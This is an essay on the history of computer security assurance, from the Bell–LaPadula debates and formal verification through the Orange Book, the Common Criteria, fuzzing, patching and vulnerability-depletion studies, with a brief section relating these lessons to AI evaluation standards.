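Bell's example supports McLean's case more than his own. The soldiers' computer is safe because it erases the files before it relabels them, and Bell acknowledged that the model would not show the erasure. A computer that skipped the erasure and published the secrets would go through the same change of state in the model. An engineer can use the model as Bell recommended, to notice a mass relabelling in a design and then ask whether the designers intended it. But a buyer who has only a proof that the design satisfies the model cannot know which of the two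 computers he is getting.

Bell also objected that McLean had drawn a universal conclusion from one example. But the example does generalise. If a definition depends only on current levels and accesses, and a computer full of Unclassified files meets it, then a computer that reached that state by relabelling secrets must meet it too.

McLean credited Debbie Cooper with identifying another problem, closer than System Z to something an engineer might build by accident. It arises if programs can lower their own current level when they have no files open. The Trojan horse from the earlier example could then read "plans", close it, drop to Unclassified and write what it had read into "notes", and every state along the way would be secure.

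### Noninterference

In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer of SRI International, a research institute in California, proposed defining security by whether one group of users can have any effect on what another group sees, rather than by listing forbidden accesses.

High-level users of a computer do not interfere with low-level users if the high-level users' commands never affect what the low-level users see. More precisely, every possible sequence of commands from both groups must look the same to the low-level users as that sequence with the high-level users' commands deleted, when both are run from the same starting state. In symbols, low(w) = low(purge(w)) for every sequence w, where low(w) is what the low-level users see when w is run and purge(w) is w without the high-level users' commands.

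This definition rules out the file lock. The accomplice's attempt to write fails if the Trojan horse has opened the file and succeeds if that command is deleted, so the accomplice sees a difference and the system fails the test. System Z also fails, because if a Top Secret user writes a message in a file and an uncleared user then reads it, deleting the write command changes what the uncleared user sees.

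Honeywell's LOCK project was the first to apply noninterference to a real system, and the team that verified the seL4 kernel later proved that the kernel satisfies a version of it. A proof of noninterference covers only what is included in the mathematical description of the computer. If that description leaves out the clock, for example, the proof does not cover signals sent through timing.

Noninterference is also a very strict definition. An officer who deliberately declassifies a report changes what uncleared users can see, so a system that lets him do it fails the test unless the designers add an exception. A British government researcher complained in 1995 that noninterference had worsened the conflict between security and usefulness. The older model had the same difficulty with the print spooler, and a better definition did not remove it, because organisations need some information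 to flow downward.

### From the definition to the machine

Even a perfect definition would have been only the start. Stephen Walker, who ran the Defense Department's computer security programme, listed the further steps at which a system could go wrong. Walker, in *The advent of trusted computer operating systems*, published in 1980, rated the risk at each one:

| Step | What could go wrong | How engineers could check it in 1980 | Risk |
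|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The rules do not suit the organisation | Review | Moderate |
| Specification | The design permits something that the policy forbids | Security statements for each part of the design | High |
| Source code | The program departs from the specification | Checking by hand or with a computer's help | High |
| Machine code | The compiler translates the program wrongly | Testing the compiler | Moderate |
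| Hardware instructions | An instruction does something unexpected | Testing and duplicate checks | Low, except in security hardware |
| Circuits and physics | A component fails | Maintenance tests | Low or very low |

A design proof shows that the specification agrees with the security model, and a code proof shows that the program agrees with the specification. Walker thought proofs about compilers were beyond the state of the art, so engineers could not yet use them against the kind of altered compiler that Karger and Schell had warned about.

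SRI started at the top of this list. Its Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS), begun in 1973, was a design for a whole operating system because the team thought a kernel would tie them too closely to one security model. They divided the design into layers and wrote a 400-page formal specification. They did much work to show that the specification satisfied a version of the Bell–LaPadula model and a similar model for protecting data from improper changes, but only a little work on code. In their 1980 report, they suggested that the initials might stand for "potentially secure operating system", which somebody might someday prove secure.

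A group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) wanted to run the Unix operating system securely on top of a kernel, and concentrated on verifying the kernel's low-level code. The group verified 35 to 40% of the kernel and said it could do the rest with enough resources, but it never finished. Its work showed that code proof was possible for parts of a real kernel, but a partial proof cannot exclude a fatal flaw in the unverified code.

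One team did complete a code proof. It used Gypsy, a verification system from the University of Texas, to verify the Encrypted Packet Interface, a security program of just over 4,000 lines. Two specialists later used the project to estimate that a highly trained person could verify perhaps two to six lines per working day. At that rate, 4,000 lines take between three and nine person-years. The 44,000 lines in the innermost ring of Multics would have taken between 33 and 100 person-years, if the work grew only in proportion to the length of the program. The specialists also thought that fewer than 200 people had the necessary skills.

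The Defense Department tried to use formal methods on a working network before these problems were solved. The network, Autodin II, was supposed to carry data at several classifications. One group of bidders proposed adding encryption to a conventional network. The other, led by Western Union, proposed a security kernel and formal verification, and won the contract in late 1976. But the department had not properly defined "kernel" or said what formal specification it required, and the parties ended up in court over what a "formal specification" was. The system gained its security certification two and a half years behind schedule. In 1982 the department cancelled it and went back to a version of the encryption plan. Formal verification was not the only reason the system failed, because officials also worried about its cost and whether it would survive an attack.

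The KSOS team had a more modest aim and got further. According to Perrine, the designers thought the existing Unix kernel, with 10,000 lines of code and 48 calls, was too large to verify. Their own kernel had only 32 calls, but they still had to split its specification into five pieces. An automatic theorem prover, with extensive human help, proved enough of the required theorems to give them significant confidence in the design. The Navy and Air Force later used KSOS in systems that controlled what information passed between secure networks. A version for newer computers was cancelled in September 1988, shortly after a user logged in to it for the first time.

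### Is a proof of the design worth having?

Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore wrote the theorem prover that checked the KSOS design. In 1985 they wrote that a program with a verified design was "unworthy of trust until the running program has been shown to implement the design". They especially distrusted projects in which one team wrote the program while an unrelated team wrote the specification and proved properties of it. Supporters had said that the exercise at least gave the government better documentation, but Boyer and Moore called it a "travesty of mathematical proof".

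Peter Neumann, who had worked with Boyer on PSOS at SRI, thought limited effort was best spent on design proofs. He reasoned that by the time anyone could prove a whole system correct from the hardware up, the vendor would be three or four versions ahead, and that a code proof was irrelevant if the specification was wrong. He wanted to use proof to find design flaws early, and did not expect it to show that the finished system was correct.

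The failures described above give each side some support. A design proof would not have caught the Multics supervisor checking one address and writing to another, or the processor skipping a check after a faulty modification, because in both cases the machine departed from its design. But the covert channel through the file lock is part of the design, so a perfect code proof would only confirm that the program reproduced it.

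SDC's experience supports Boyer and Moore's complaint about separate teams. Clark Weissman, who had led the ADEPT-50 work, recalled that on early projects such as Autodin II the programmers could not understand the formal specifications. When SDC gave the specification work to mathematicians instead, the program was finished before the specification. The mathematicians then derived the specification from the code, so it was no longer an independent statement of what the code should do.

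In 1984, SDC began work on Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network. The company taught the programmers the formal notation and made the mathematicians read the code. They found problems early, as Neumann had hoped, but they wrote and proved each specification about three times on average before it had the right amount of detail. They also relied on careful reading to connect the specification to the program, the step that Boyer and Moore wanted proved.

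In 1979 Grace Nibaldi of Mitre proposed grading secure systems on a scale that required proof of the design at one grade and of the source code as well at higher grades. When the government later published the Orange Book, even its highest class, A1, required proof only of the design. Officials expected to add a class, A2, for systems with verified code, but never did.

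## Why was the Orange Book abandoned?

The US government abandoned the Orange Book in two stages. By about 1990, officials had largely stopped expecting manufacturers to build systems in its highest classes, because hardly anyone was buying them. Governments kept evaluating ordinary commercial products for two more decades, until the US government concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems improved security too little to justify their cost.

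The Orange Book came out of a change in how the Defense Department planned to obtain secure computers. The Anderson panel had assumed that the government would finish the research, write specifications and find suppliers to meet them. When Lipner, who served on the panel, reread its report, he was struck by how little attention it paid to the computer industry, which had many other customers. In the late 1970s Stephen Walker adopted a different plan, in which manufacturers would build security into their normal products and a government centre would grade the results.

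Walker wanted this centre to persuade companies, but the NSA was used to telling makers of code equipment exactly what to build. He therefore proposed putting the centre in the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency. MacKenzie and Pottinger recount that in August 1980 the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, pounded his desk and threatened to go to the President to stop him. The centre opened inside the NSA in 1981, with Roger Schell as its deputy director.

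### From D to A1

The book's official title was *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, or TCSEC. Sheila Brand was its main author, and it appeared in August 1983. Schaefer, who contributed to it, remembers earlier drafts with powder blue, white and olive green covers. It had seven classes, and each one kept the requirements of the class below. In 1982 officials gave examples of systems that they expected to fit each class:

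| Class | What it added | Example from 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| D, Minimal Protection | Nothing | Any product that nobody had evaluated |
| C1, Discretionary Security Protection | Users can decide who shares their files | Unix |
| C2, Controlled Access Protection | Security logs, and a guarantee that new files contain no data left over from deleted ones | Add-on security products for IBM mainframes |
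| B1, Labeled Security Protection | Classification labels, with rules against reading up and writing down that users cannot waive | GCOS III, as modified for military command centres |
| B2, Structured Protection | A formal security model | Multics, as modified for the Pentagon |
| B3, Security Domains | A convincing argument that the specification agrees with the model | The Multics kernel that the Air Force stopped funding in 1976 |
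| A1, Verified Design | A proof, made with an approved tool, that the specification agrees with the model | SCOMP and KSOS |

The lower classes differed mainly in the features they required, while the higher classes differed increasingly in assurance, the evidence that those features worked. A1 required the same features as B3 but stronger evidence.

The Orange Book bundled features and assurance together, so a manufacturer could not combine a few features from C1 with the level of proof from A1. Walker defended this as a shorthand for ordinary managers, who would know which class they needed without knowing what went into it. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) adds that a few fixed classes concentrated demand, so a manufacturer could spread its costs over more customers. But bundling left no place for a simple product with very strong assurance. Critics in Europe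 thought this was part of why proofs were so difficult, because a system needed many features to qualify for the class that required proof.

The centre expected manufacturers to get their existing products rated C2 quickly and then add labels to reach B1. Its staff called B1 "training wheels" for the label-based rules. They assumed that customers would want those rules and that manufacturers would soon move on to B2 and above, where the staff thought the interesting work was.

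### Arguments with the evaluators

The first results surprised some manufacturers. Officials had used IBM's RACF, an add-on security product, as an example of C2, but in 1984 the centre rated it only C1. According to Lipner, people at the time thought this was because RACF did not clear old data from the space it gave to new files. IBM's engineers thought that clearing it would slow the computer too much, but a competing product did so and received a C2.

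The text of the Orange Book at least made RACF's problem clear. Other requirements were harder to understand for people who hadn't written them, because the writers had worked on computer security together for years and had removed the examples before publication. New evaluators had to decide what counted as a "named object" that needed access controls. They argued with manufacturers about whether the term covered the channels through which programs exchange messages, and about how far a system had to monitor operators who could walk up to the machine and take a tape off the shelf.

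Many of these arguments took place on an online forum that the centre set up in 1985. One contributor wrote that "security relevant" meant "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". A manufacturer could not design a product in advance to meet that definition.

The evaluators also demanded far more paperwork than the book seemed to require for C2 and B1. They argued, reasonably, that they could not judge a system they did not understand. But manufacturers often had incomplete or outdated design documents, so they hired people to write new ones for the evaluators. The manufacturers' own programmers did not use these new documents.

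### "C2 by '92"

By the end of 1990 the centre had completed 20 evaluations. In three of them, the product had reached B2 or above. Officials had already begun to aim lower. A policy issued in 1987 required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, and the centre adopted the slogan "C2 by '92". Lipner's figures for completed evaluations show what happened next:

| Class | 1984–1990 | 1991–1998 | Total |
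|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C2 | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| B1 | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| B2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| A1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| All | 20 | 56 | 76 |

C2 and B1 account for 60 of the 76 evaluations. The totals overstate the number of different products because some manufacturers had several versions evaluated. A few of the products were databases or network components. Repeat evaluations also help explain why the higher classes seem to have done better after 1990. Several covered new versions of SCOMP, and two covered Secure Xenix, a B2 operating system for personal computers. IBM had built Secure Xenix in the mid-1980s and then given it to Walker's consulting company rather than keep selling it. Lipner writes that nobody started a new system aimed at B2 or above in these years.

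The policy did make C2 ratings normal. Most manufacturers had their standard operating systems evaluated, and a government office would have found it hard to buy one without the rating. But the rating could mean very little in practice. For example, Windows NT's C2 rating applied only to a computer with no network connection and no removable disks (Schneier on Security, *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World*, 2001).

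### SCOMP

SCOMP began in the 1970s as part of the Air Force's plan to give Multics a security kernel. Honeywell was to build a small secure computer to handle communications between the main machine and its users' terminals. When the money for the Multics kernel ran out in 1976, the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, kept the SCOMP project going. Honeywell's government contracting division turned SCOMP into a standalone computer with an operating system similar to Unix.

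In 1985 SCOMP became the first system to get an A1 rating. Verifying the design took its developers a very large amount of work. The tools were slow and could not fully process a complicated specification, so people had to do many parts of the analysis by hand. But they finished the verification, and the government accepted it.

Honeywell sold "under 30" of the original version of SCOMP, which never broke even, according to C. Bonneau, whom Pottinger interviewed in 1993. When Honeywell decided to move SCOMP to newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would attract at most 5% more customers than a B3 rating. Honeywell then stopped the formal work and aimed for B3.

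These figures come from one person's memory, but the product's later history is consistent with them. New versions passed further evaluations in the 1990s, and BAE Systems was still selling a descendant in 2014. Lipner calls it the only survivor of the high-security systems. Some customers wanted a very secure computer, but Honeywell's decision suggests that few would pay extra for the proof.

### The VAX security kernel

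The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) started a more ambitious project in 1981, a security kernel for its popular VAX computers. The kernel would act as a virtual machine monitor, a program that lets several operating systems share one computer as if each had its own. A study in 1982 concluded that this was feasible, and DEC had a research prototype running by 1984. Full tests at outside sites did not begin until late 1989.

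The developers reported that these tests were highly successful and that the kernel could earn an A1 rating, but they had not yet done everything the rating required. The kernel had grown to almost 50,000 executable statements, and DEC never completed the formal specification, which would have been more than 12,000 lines long. Lipner, the manager responsible, admitted that the specification writers and the programmers had never worked together as closely as he wanted.

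DEC cancelled the project in 1990. Lipner told Pottinger that the market was too small and that cancelling made more business sense than selling an unprofitable product, though some of the developers thought there were enough potential customers. Lipner also said that the VAX models the kernel ran on were by then slow and expensive compared with newer ones, and that DEC was offering a time-sharing system when many customers had moved to desktop workstations. The developers wrote in their own paper that potential users complained about the lack of support for Ethernet, the standard way of connecting computers in an office. The State Department also restricted exports of B3 and A1 operating systems so tightly that the developers expected trouble selling the kernel even to close NATO allies.

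DEC had plans to fix the technical shortcomings. Lipner did not think that customers would ever repay the cost.

### Which explanation fits?

SCOMP shows that formal proof was possible, at least for a system's design. The difficulty mattered because it cost money. Smith (2013) reports in *TCSEC* that the trusted computing base of LOCK, which Honeywell designed around noninterference, took 211,000 working hours. That is more than 100 person-years, although it includes ordinary development as well as proof.

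The government made proof harder than it had to be. Developers of approved verification tools had to convert them to run on the centre's Multics computer, just as other researchers were moving to machines of their own. The government then restricted exports of the tools. Walker, whose programme had paid for much of this research, compared the tools to giant oak trees that vines were killing.

A second explanation is that the Orange Book's idea of security was wrong for most customers. Banks cared more about stopping people from altering records than from reading above their clearance, and bank employees had no clearances. Lipner writes that by 1990 it was evident that commercial customers would not use the label-based rules.

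Even military users struggled with such rules. Schaefer recalls that users of ADEPT-50 during the Vietnam War kept creating files that nobody else could open. The system gave each new file a level high enough to cover every file its author had opened in that session, and only people with access to all of those files could open the new one. The Naval Research Laboratory later tried an email system based on the Bell–LaPadula model and found it almost unusable.

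This largely explains why demand for the B and A classes was weak, but not why Honeywell dropped from A1 to B3, because systems in both classes enforced the same rules. Customers who had already accepted the model still saw little value in a proof.

Slow evaluation did damage elsewhere. Blacker, SDC's network security system, spent five years in evaluation before it received its A1 rating in 1991. The National Research Council complained that evaluating finished products delayed their release, and recommended an independent review of the design followed by evaluation of systems already in use. But SCOMP had its rating by 1985 and still sold badly, and DEC cancelled the VAX kernel for lack of a market before it had a rating. The eight years DEC spent developing the kernel hurt it more than evaluation did.

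Export controls and the move to workstations helped persuade DEC that too few customers would buy the VAX kernel. The controls cannot explain why Honeywell chose B3 over A1, since they applied to both. They also reflected a conflict inside the government. The NSA wanted Americans to have secure computers, but it also gathered intelligence from foreign computers, and good security abroad would make that harder.

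Buyers' unwillingness to pay is the only explanation that fits both systems, and most of the other explanations help to account for it. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle. Very secure systems took so long to build and evaluate that they were expensive and out of date when they reached the market. Buyers chose cheaper, newer systems, so manufacturers had fewer customers to share the cost, and the price of each system rose further.

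Government offices were among those buyers. Bonneau recalled requests for proposals that seemed to demand strong security until officials waived or weakened the requirement. The C2 policy shows that a firm purchasing rule could change what manufacturers did, but many of them could reach C2 by improving products they already sold, and the policy gave them no reason to build an A1 system.

### The Common Criteria

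The centre evaluated only American companies' products, so other governments set up their own schemes. Several European countries agreed on shared criteria, so a company selling on both sides of the Atlantic needed two evaluations. Governments began negotiating a common scheme in the early 1990s. The resulting Common Criteria replaced both the Orange Book and the European criteria at the end of the decade.

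The Common Criteria largely followed the European practice of grading assurance separately from features. Walker disliked this. He had said that under a similar American draft, buyers would "pick and choose" whatever they wanted and get hurt. The Common Criteria grades assurance from level 1 to level 7. Smith found that level 4, which some specialists consider barely tolerable, dominated recent evaluations. In 2006 a US government audit reported that an evaluation at this level took 9 to 25 months and cost $150,000 to $350,000.

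In the late 1990s, outside researchers began publishing flaws in commercial products, so people could see whether evaluated products had fewer. Lipner reports that evaluated products "fared no better under attack than any others". He cites a 2008 conference talk on the Common Criteria but gives no counts of flaws, so his statement is best read as an industry practitioner's judgement.

Lipner does not name the classes he means. Outsiders were attacking widely sold commercial products, so the evidence probably covers C2, B1 and the early Common Criteria evaluations. It can hardly include A1, which had only four evaluations and whose best-known product had fewer than 30 sales. The Orange Book had never treated the C classes as safe for a machine that held secret files and had uncleared users. The poor showing of C2 products is therefore strong evidence against spending so much money and paperwork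 on evaluating them, but little evidence against A1.

The governments behind the Common Criteria reached a similar view. Some began to question the process in 2005, and they eventually decided that detailed examinations based on design documents had brought no benefit. They turned to narrow lists of security features, with specified tests for each one. In March 2014 the American scheme, the direct successor to the centre behind the Orange Book, announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost. From then on it would test only whether particular features worked.

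### Was A1 a blind alley?

Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good. He credits it with making manufacturers pay attention to security and with leading governments to cooperate on evaluation. But he thinks it diverted researchers and manufacturers into "blind alleys" such as label-based rules, formal models of those rules, excessive documentation and features that customers never used.

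He had helped to shape the programme he was criticising, as a member of the Anderson panel and a reviewer of the Orange Book, and had cancelled one of its most promising products. His judgement rests mostly on what customers valued, and the sales of SCOMP and the fate of the VAX kernel support him on that point. But the label-based rules were more widely used than he thought. He wrote in 2015 that few people seemed to use SELinux, a version of Linux that includes them. Google had already made it a standard part of Android phones, where it confines apps and system services instead of enforcing security clearances.

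Schaefer has a higher opinion of the book. He describes it as a distillation of what many researchers considered the soundest proven principles for protecting information, and recalls that many of its authors thought the principles would also work for databases and networks. When Blacker's developers applied them to a network, they often had trouble deciding what counted as a subject or an object, and their design proof did not cover Blacker's encryption functions.

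At a conference in 2013, Schell argued that a system properly evaluated in the higher classes should never need a security patch, and gave Blacker and the evaluated version of Multics as examples. He and some NSA veterans said that one Multics system at the agency had run for 20 years without any patches. Smith, who was on the same panel, replied that the Multics systems he had used did get fixes, and that nobody had offered evidence that the unpatched system had stayed secure.

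Smith is right that a lack of patches proves little. The owners may not have known about flaws that a capable attacker could have found, and an NSA computer was much less exposed than a commercial product. Multics is also an odd example for a defender of A1, because its B2 rating did not require a proof of the design. Its success would be evidence for careful design and thorough evaluation more than for proof.

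LOCK provides some evidence that testing finds flaws that formal assurance misses. Smith's company used LOCK to build a mail guard, a computer that controls which messages pass between classified and less classified networks. During a 90-day study, the testing team found many more flaws in the mail guard than the assurance team did. Smith compares formal assurance to a dog trained to sniff for drugs, which finds what it looks for and misses other things.

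The study shows that a system built to A1 requirements still needed a great deal of ordinary testing. It counted every kind of flaw, including ones unrelated to security, so the assurance team did not necessarily miss ways to steal secrets. Schell told Smith that the LOCK figures were very different from those of other A1 projects, and concluded that LOCK's developers had not followed the process correctly. He had no documents to support this, and Smith says that published papers on LOCK contradict him.

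The mail guard never got an A1 rating. The NSA was not prepared to pay for the evaluation, and the software was hard to move to newer hardware. But the agency accepted the argument that the mail guard was secure and adopted it anyway. Smith had heard that military command centres were still using it in about 2007. This somewhat supports the view that high assurance could produce a useful system, at least when one customer with a specific need paid for it. Nobody has published a record of attacks on the mail guard, SCOMP or Blacker that would show how well they kept intruders out.

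### Standards for testing AI

In late 2024 Microsoft began asking experts from eight fields what their experience of testing could teach people who evaluate AI. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* (2025), the cybersecurity expert Stewart Baker recalls that many experts were sure the way to secure time-sharing computers was to set security standards and test systems against them. Baker thinks this is still the closest thing to an answer that anyone has, but calls it "at best a partial success". He blames politics and policy for much of the failure, and expects the same history to reveal a good deal about how AI standards will succeed and fail.

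Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, which introduces the case studies, credits Baker with the idea that a testing scheme carries the "DNA" of the period when it was designed. The experts agreed that such early choices are hard to undo. The Orange Book, for example, was written for time-sharing computers full of classified files, and manufacturers were still building to that design when their customers wanted networked workstations. Microsoft also wants AI evaluation to keep pace with the technology. A five-year evaluation like Blacker's would be useless to a company that replaces its AI models every few months, and customers would learn little about a model from a rating like Windows NT's once the model was connected to the internet.

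## What replaced formal evaluation, and did it work?

Software companies replaced formal evaluation with finding flaws and releasing fixes for as long as a product was in use. This slowly made old code safer, but new code kept introducing flaws. The largest measured improvement came when programmers switched to languages that rule out one common class of flaw.

Ross Anderson's *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020) calls the world of the Common Criteria "moribund". Anderson thought most people would now find it quaint to trust a device because somebody had paid a laboratory $100,000 to test it five years earlier. Buyers had begun to care more about how long and how diligently the vendor would keep patching it. Anderson's rough measure of assurance for a new product was whether "capable motivated people have beat up on the system enough", though he then asked how anyone would define "enough".

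### Feeding programs noise

During a storm in the late 1980s, a computer scientist was working from home over a telephone line. The rain put stray characters into his commands, and he was surprised to see them crash commonly used programs. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) followed this up with an experiment, described in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*. They wrote a program called "fuzz" that produced random characters, and fed its output to 88 standard Unix programs, including editors, compilers and a mail program. A script ran each program on streams of up to 100,000 characters and recorded whether it crashed. The researchers also counted programs that hung, or ran indefinitely without responding properly.

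| Computer and version of Unix | Programs tested | Crashed or hung | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEC VAXstation, 4.3BSD | 85 | 25 | 29.4% |
| Sun 4, SunOS | 83 | 21 | 25.3% |
| HP Bobcat, 4.3BSD | 75 | 25 | 33.3% |
| Citrus 80386, SCO Xenix | 55 | 16 | 29.1% |
| IBM PS/2, AIX 1.1 | 49 | 12 | 24.5% |
| Sequent Symmetry, Dynix | 73 | 19 | 26.0% |

IBM had put AIX through commercial product testing, and random noise still broke about a quarter of its programs.

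One of the most common causes was a program that wrote past the end of an array. A C programmer might set aside 50 bytes for a word and never check that the word fits. A 51st character then overwrites whatever comes next in memory. Further characters may overwrite the address the processor returns to when the current routine finishes, so an attacker who chooses them can choose what the computer does next. The Internet worm of 1988 got into many machines this way, through the C function gets(), which copies a line of input without checking its length. The same function let random text crash two network programs.

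The researchers counted a program as failing if it crashed or hung, whatever the input. This definition applied to every program, so they needed no model of the ones they tested. It is also too coarse for fuzzing of this kind to detect a program that gives a secret file to the wrong user without crashing or hanging. Miller and colleagues wrote that only formal verification could support a claim to have found every bug, and that they could not even estimate how many remained.

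When Miller, Koski and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1995, the programs were noticeably more reliable but still failed at significant rates. Miller (2020) tried the same basic technique on current systems, thirty years after it became public. It broke 9 of 74 programs on Linux (12%), 15 of 78 on FreeBSD (19%) and 12 of 76 on macOS (16%). These failure rates were somewhat higher than those in the studies of 1995, 2000 and 2006.

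Modern fuzzers also use feedback from the program. Suppose a program reads a file only if the first four bytes match a certain marker. Each random guess has one chance in about 4.3 billion of matching. But if the program checks one byte at a time, a fuzzer that tracks which lines of code have run can detect when the first byte is correct, keep it and move on to the second. It needs at most 256 guesses for each byte, or 1,024 in total. This feedback would not help a fuzzer find a trap door that compares a long key in a single step.

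### Publishing flaws and paying for them

Outside researchers began publishing flaws on mailing lists in the 1990s, partly because vendors often ignored private reports. Researchers gradually adopted a convention of telling the vendor first and publishing once a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. Vendors adapted by making patches routine. Microsoft, for example, moved to a monthly schedule in 2003.

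A patch protects only those who install it. It also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Customers who are slow to update may therefore be in more danger after a patch comes out than before.

Many companies and projects also pay outsiders to report security flaws, through "bug bounties". The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ran one from 2019 until January 2026. They paid a little over $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities, or about $1,100 each, according to *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (2026) by AISLE, a company that uses AI to look for security flaws. The payments were low, but only 5% of the submissions in 2025 were genuine, so a small team had to read about 20 reports for each real flaw. Many of the bad reports were AI-generated, and the maintainers closed the programme because of them.

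A penetration tester usually produces a list of flaws in one system, while a red team picks a goal, such as taking over the payroll, and uses whatever works, including forged emails. The organisation learns whether its staff noticed the intrusion and how quickly they reacted. In a 1997 exercise called Eligible Receiver, an NSA team got into Pentagon networks with publicly available hacking tools, and hardly anyone there noticed.

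### Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle

In 2001 two worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread through flaws in Microsoft's web server. In January 2002 Bill Gates told employees that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security, they should choose security. Microsoft then halted most work on new Windows features for about two months while its developers took security training and reviewed their code. It later turned this campaign into a compulsory process, the Security Development Lifecycle. Lipner, who had cancelled DEC's VAX security kernel in 1990, helped design it.

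Under the new routine, developers take security training before they start. While designing a product, they draw a diagram of how data moves through it and ask, at each point, how an attacker could impersonate someone, alter the data or read it. They are not allowed to use functions with a bad security record, such as gets(). Tools scan the code for known kinds of mistake, and testers fuzz the parts that read files or network traffic. A security team reviews the product before release, and another group handles reports of flaws afterwards.

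The Orange Book's evaluators had studied documents that many manufacturers wrote only for them. Microsoft's reviewers worked alongside the developers on the same release schedule, and they could use what they learned from one flaw to write a rule for every product. But nobody tried to prove that a product met a specification, so a product could pass every step and still contain serious flaws.

Microsoft reported that Windows Server 2003 had far fewer serious security bulletins in its first year than Windows 2000 did. This is some evidence that the routine helped, but the number of bulletins also depends on how hard people look for flaws, and Microsoft was counting its own bulletins.

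### The arithmetic of layers

Other defences, called exploit mitigations, assume that some flaws will remain and try to make them harder to exploit. One is the stack canary, a random number that the compiler places between an array and the return address. Text that runs past the end of the array overwrites the number before it reaches the return address. The program checks the number before using the address and stops if the number has changed. Another mitigation loads programs at unpredictable places in memory, so that an attacker who controls the return address does not know where to point it.

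Mitigations slow programs down and use memory and battery power. Attackers also keep finding ways around them, which Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) describes as a cat-and-mouse game.

Defenders therefore combine several layers of protection, an approach called defence in depth. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, 0.1% of attacks get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

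Now suppose that 5% of attacks defeat every layer for the same reason. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall, so it must miss about 5.3% of the remaining 95%. The share that gets past all three is 5% + 95% × 0.053³, or about 5.01%. That is about 50 times the 0.1% that would get through if the layers failed independently, even though each layer's miss rate is the same.

| Layers | Attacks that get through if the layers fail independently | Attacks that get through if 5% defeat every layer |
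|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.26% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.00% |

When the layers fail from a common cause, the third and fourth add almost no protection. Testing each layer separately will not reveal this, because the tests show a 10% miss rate with or without a common cause. To detect the problem, someone has to attack all the layers together.

It is not rare for a single cause to defeat several defenses. A flaw that lets an attacker read a program's memory can reveal both the canary's value and where the code is loaded, and so defeat both mitigations. In an older example, Karger and Schell's break-in to Multics also let them falsify its records.

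The percentages also assume that attackers choose their attacks at random. An attacker who makes 100 random attempts has about a 10% chance of getting in if the layers are independent, and more than a 99% chance if they share a weakness. An attacker who knows the shared weakness needs only one attempt.

Layers of defense work better when they fail for different reasons. Google nearly shipped a version of Android with a flaw in CrabbyAVIF, an image decoder, that let data run past the end of its area of memory. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) recounts that the decoder was written in Rust, a language designed to prevent such errors, but that the flaw was in a section where programmers had switched off some of Rust's checks. Android's memory allocator put off-limits "guard pages" around large blocks of data. Data that ran over hit a guard page and crashed the program, so an attacker could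 not have used the flaw. The allocator did not depend on Rust's checks, so it still worked when they were off. But it was not mandatory on every Android device, so Google still treated the fix as a high priority.

### Does finding flaws leave fewer of them?

By 2002, volunteers and companies were publishing more than a thousand flaws a year. Rescorla asked in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) whether the effort was doing any good.

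He compared two choices open to someone who has just found a flaw. If she publishes it along with a fix, attackers learn about it and break into computers whose owners have not yet installed the fix. Call the cost of these break-ins C_pub. If she keeps quiet, nothing happens unless an attacker finds the same flaw, which has probability p. In that case the attacker exploits it secretly for a while, at a cost of C_priv, and the public break-ins follow once the secret gets out. Publishing lowers the expected cost only if:

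p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

p has to be more than 50% if secret attacks do as much damage as public ones, and more than 91% if they do a tenth as much. Rescorla thought secret attacks usually did less damage, because few people knew how to carry them out.

The value of p depends on how many flaws there are. Two people will seldom find the same flaw if a program has an almost endless supply, and publishing then does more harm than good. A limited supply should run down, so that people find flaws less and less often. Rescorla looked for such a decline in a government database, using flaws reported in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, and found no significant trend in any of them. He also grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

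Rescorla then pooled 1,391 flaws and deliberately did not correct for several biases that exaggerated the decline, but the decline he found was still slow. He gave the half-life of a flaw as two and a half years in one passage and three and a half in another, while the curve he fitted implies 2.8 years.

Rescorla could see no benefit big enough to justify the effort of finding flaws, though he did not conclude that the work was useless. His main difficulty was that nobody had recorded how hard people were searching. A steady rate of discovery could mean that flaws were plentiful, or that they were getting scarcer while the searchers got better. He excluded research on new kinds of flaw and on automatic ways of finding flaws, which he thought might well be worthwhile.

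Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), replied with a study of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers were known for their attention to security. They traced 140 flaws through the source code to find when each was introduced. Of these, 87 were already there when the study's seven-and-a-half-year period began in 1998. People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found about two-thirds of the old flaws by the end. But it took at least 2.6 years for half of the reported ones to be found.

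The two studies' findings conflict less than they seem to. Ozment and Schechter criticised the government database for often omitting older versions of a program that shared a flaw. Rescorla had recognised this problem and argued that it would make flaws seem to run out faster, so it does not explain why he saw no decline. Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD because its developers searched their own code unusually hard, and that effort more likely explains the different results. Years of patching by skilled people can deplete the flaws in a body of code, but neither study shows that this happens in ordinary products.

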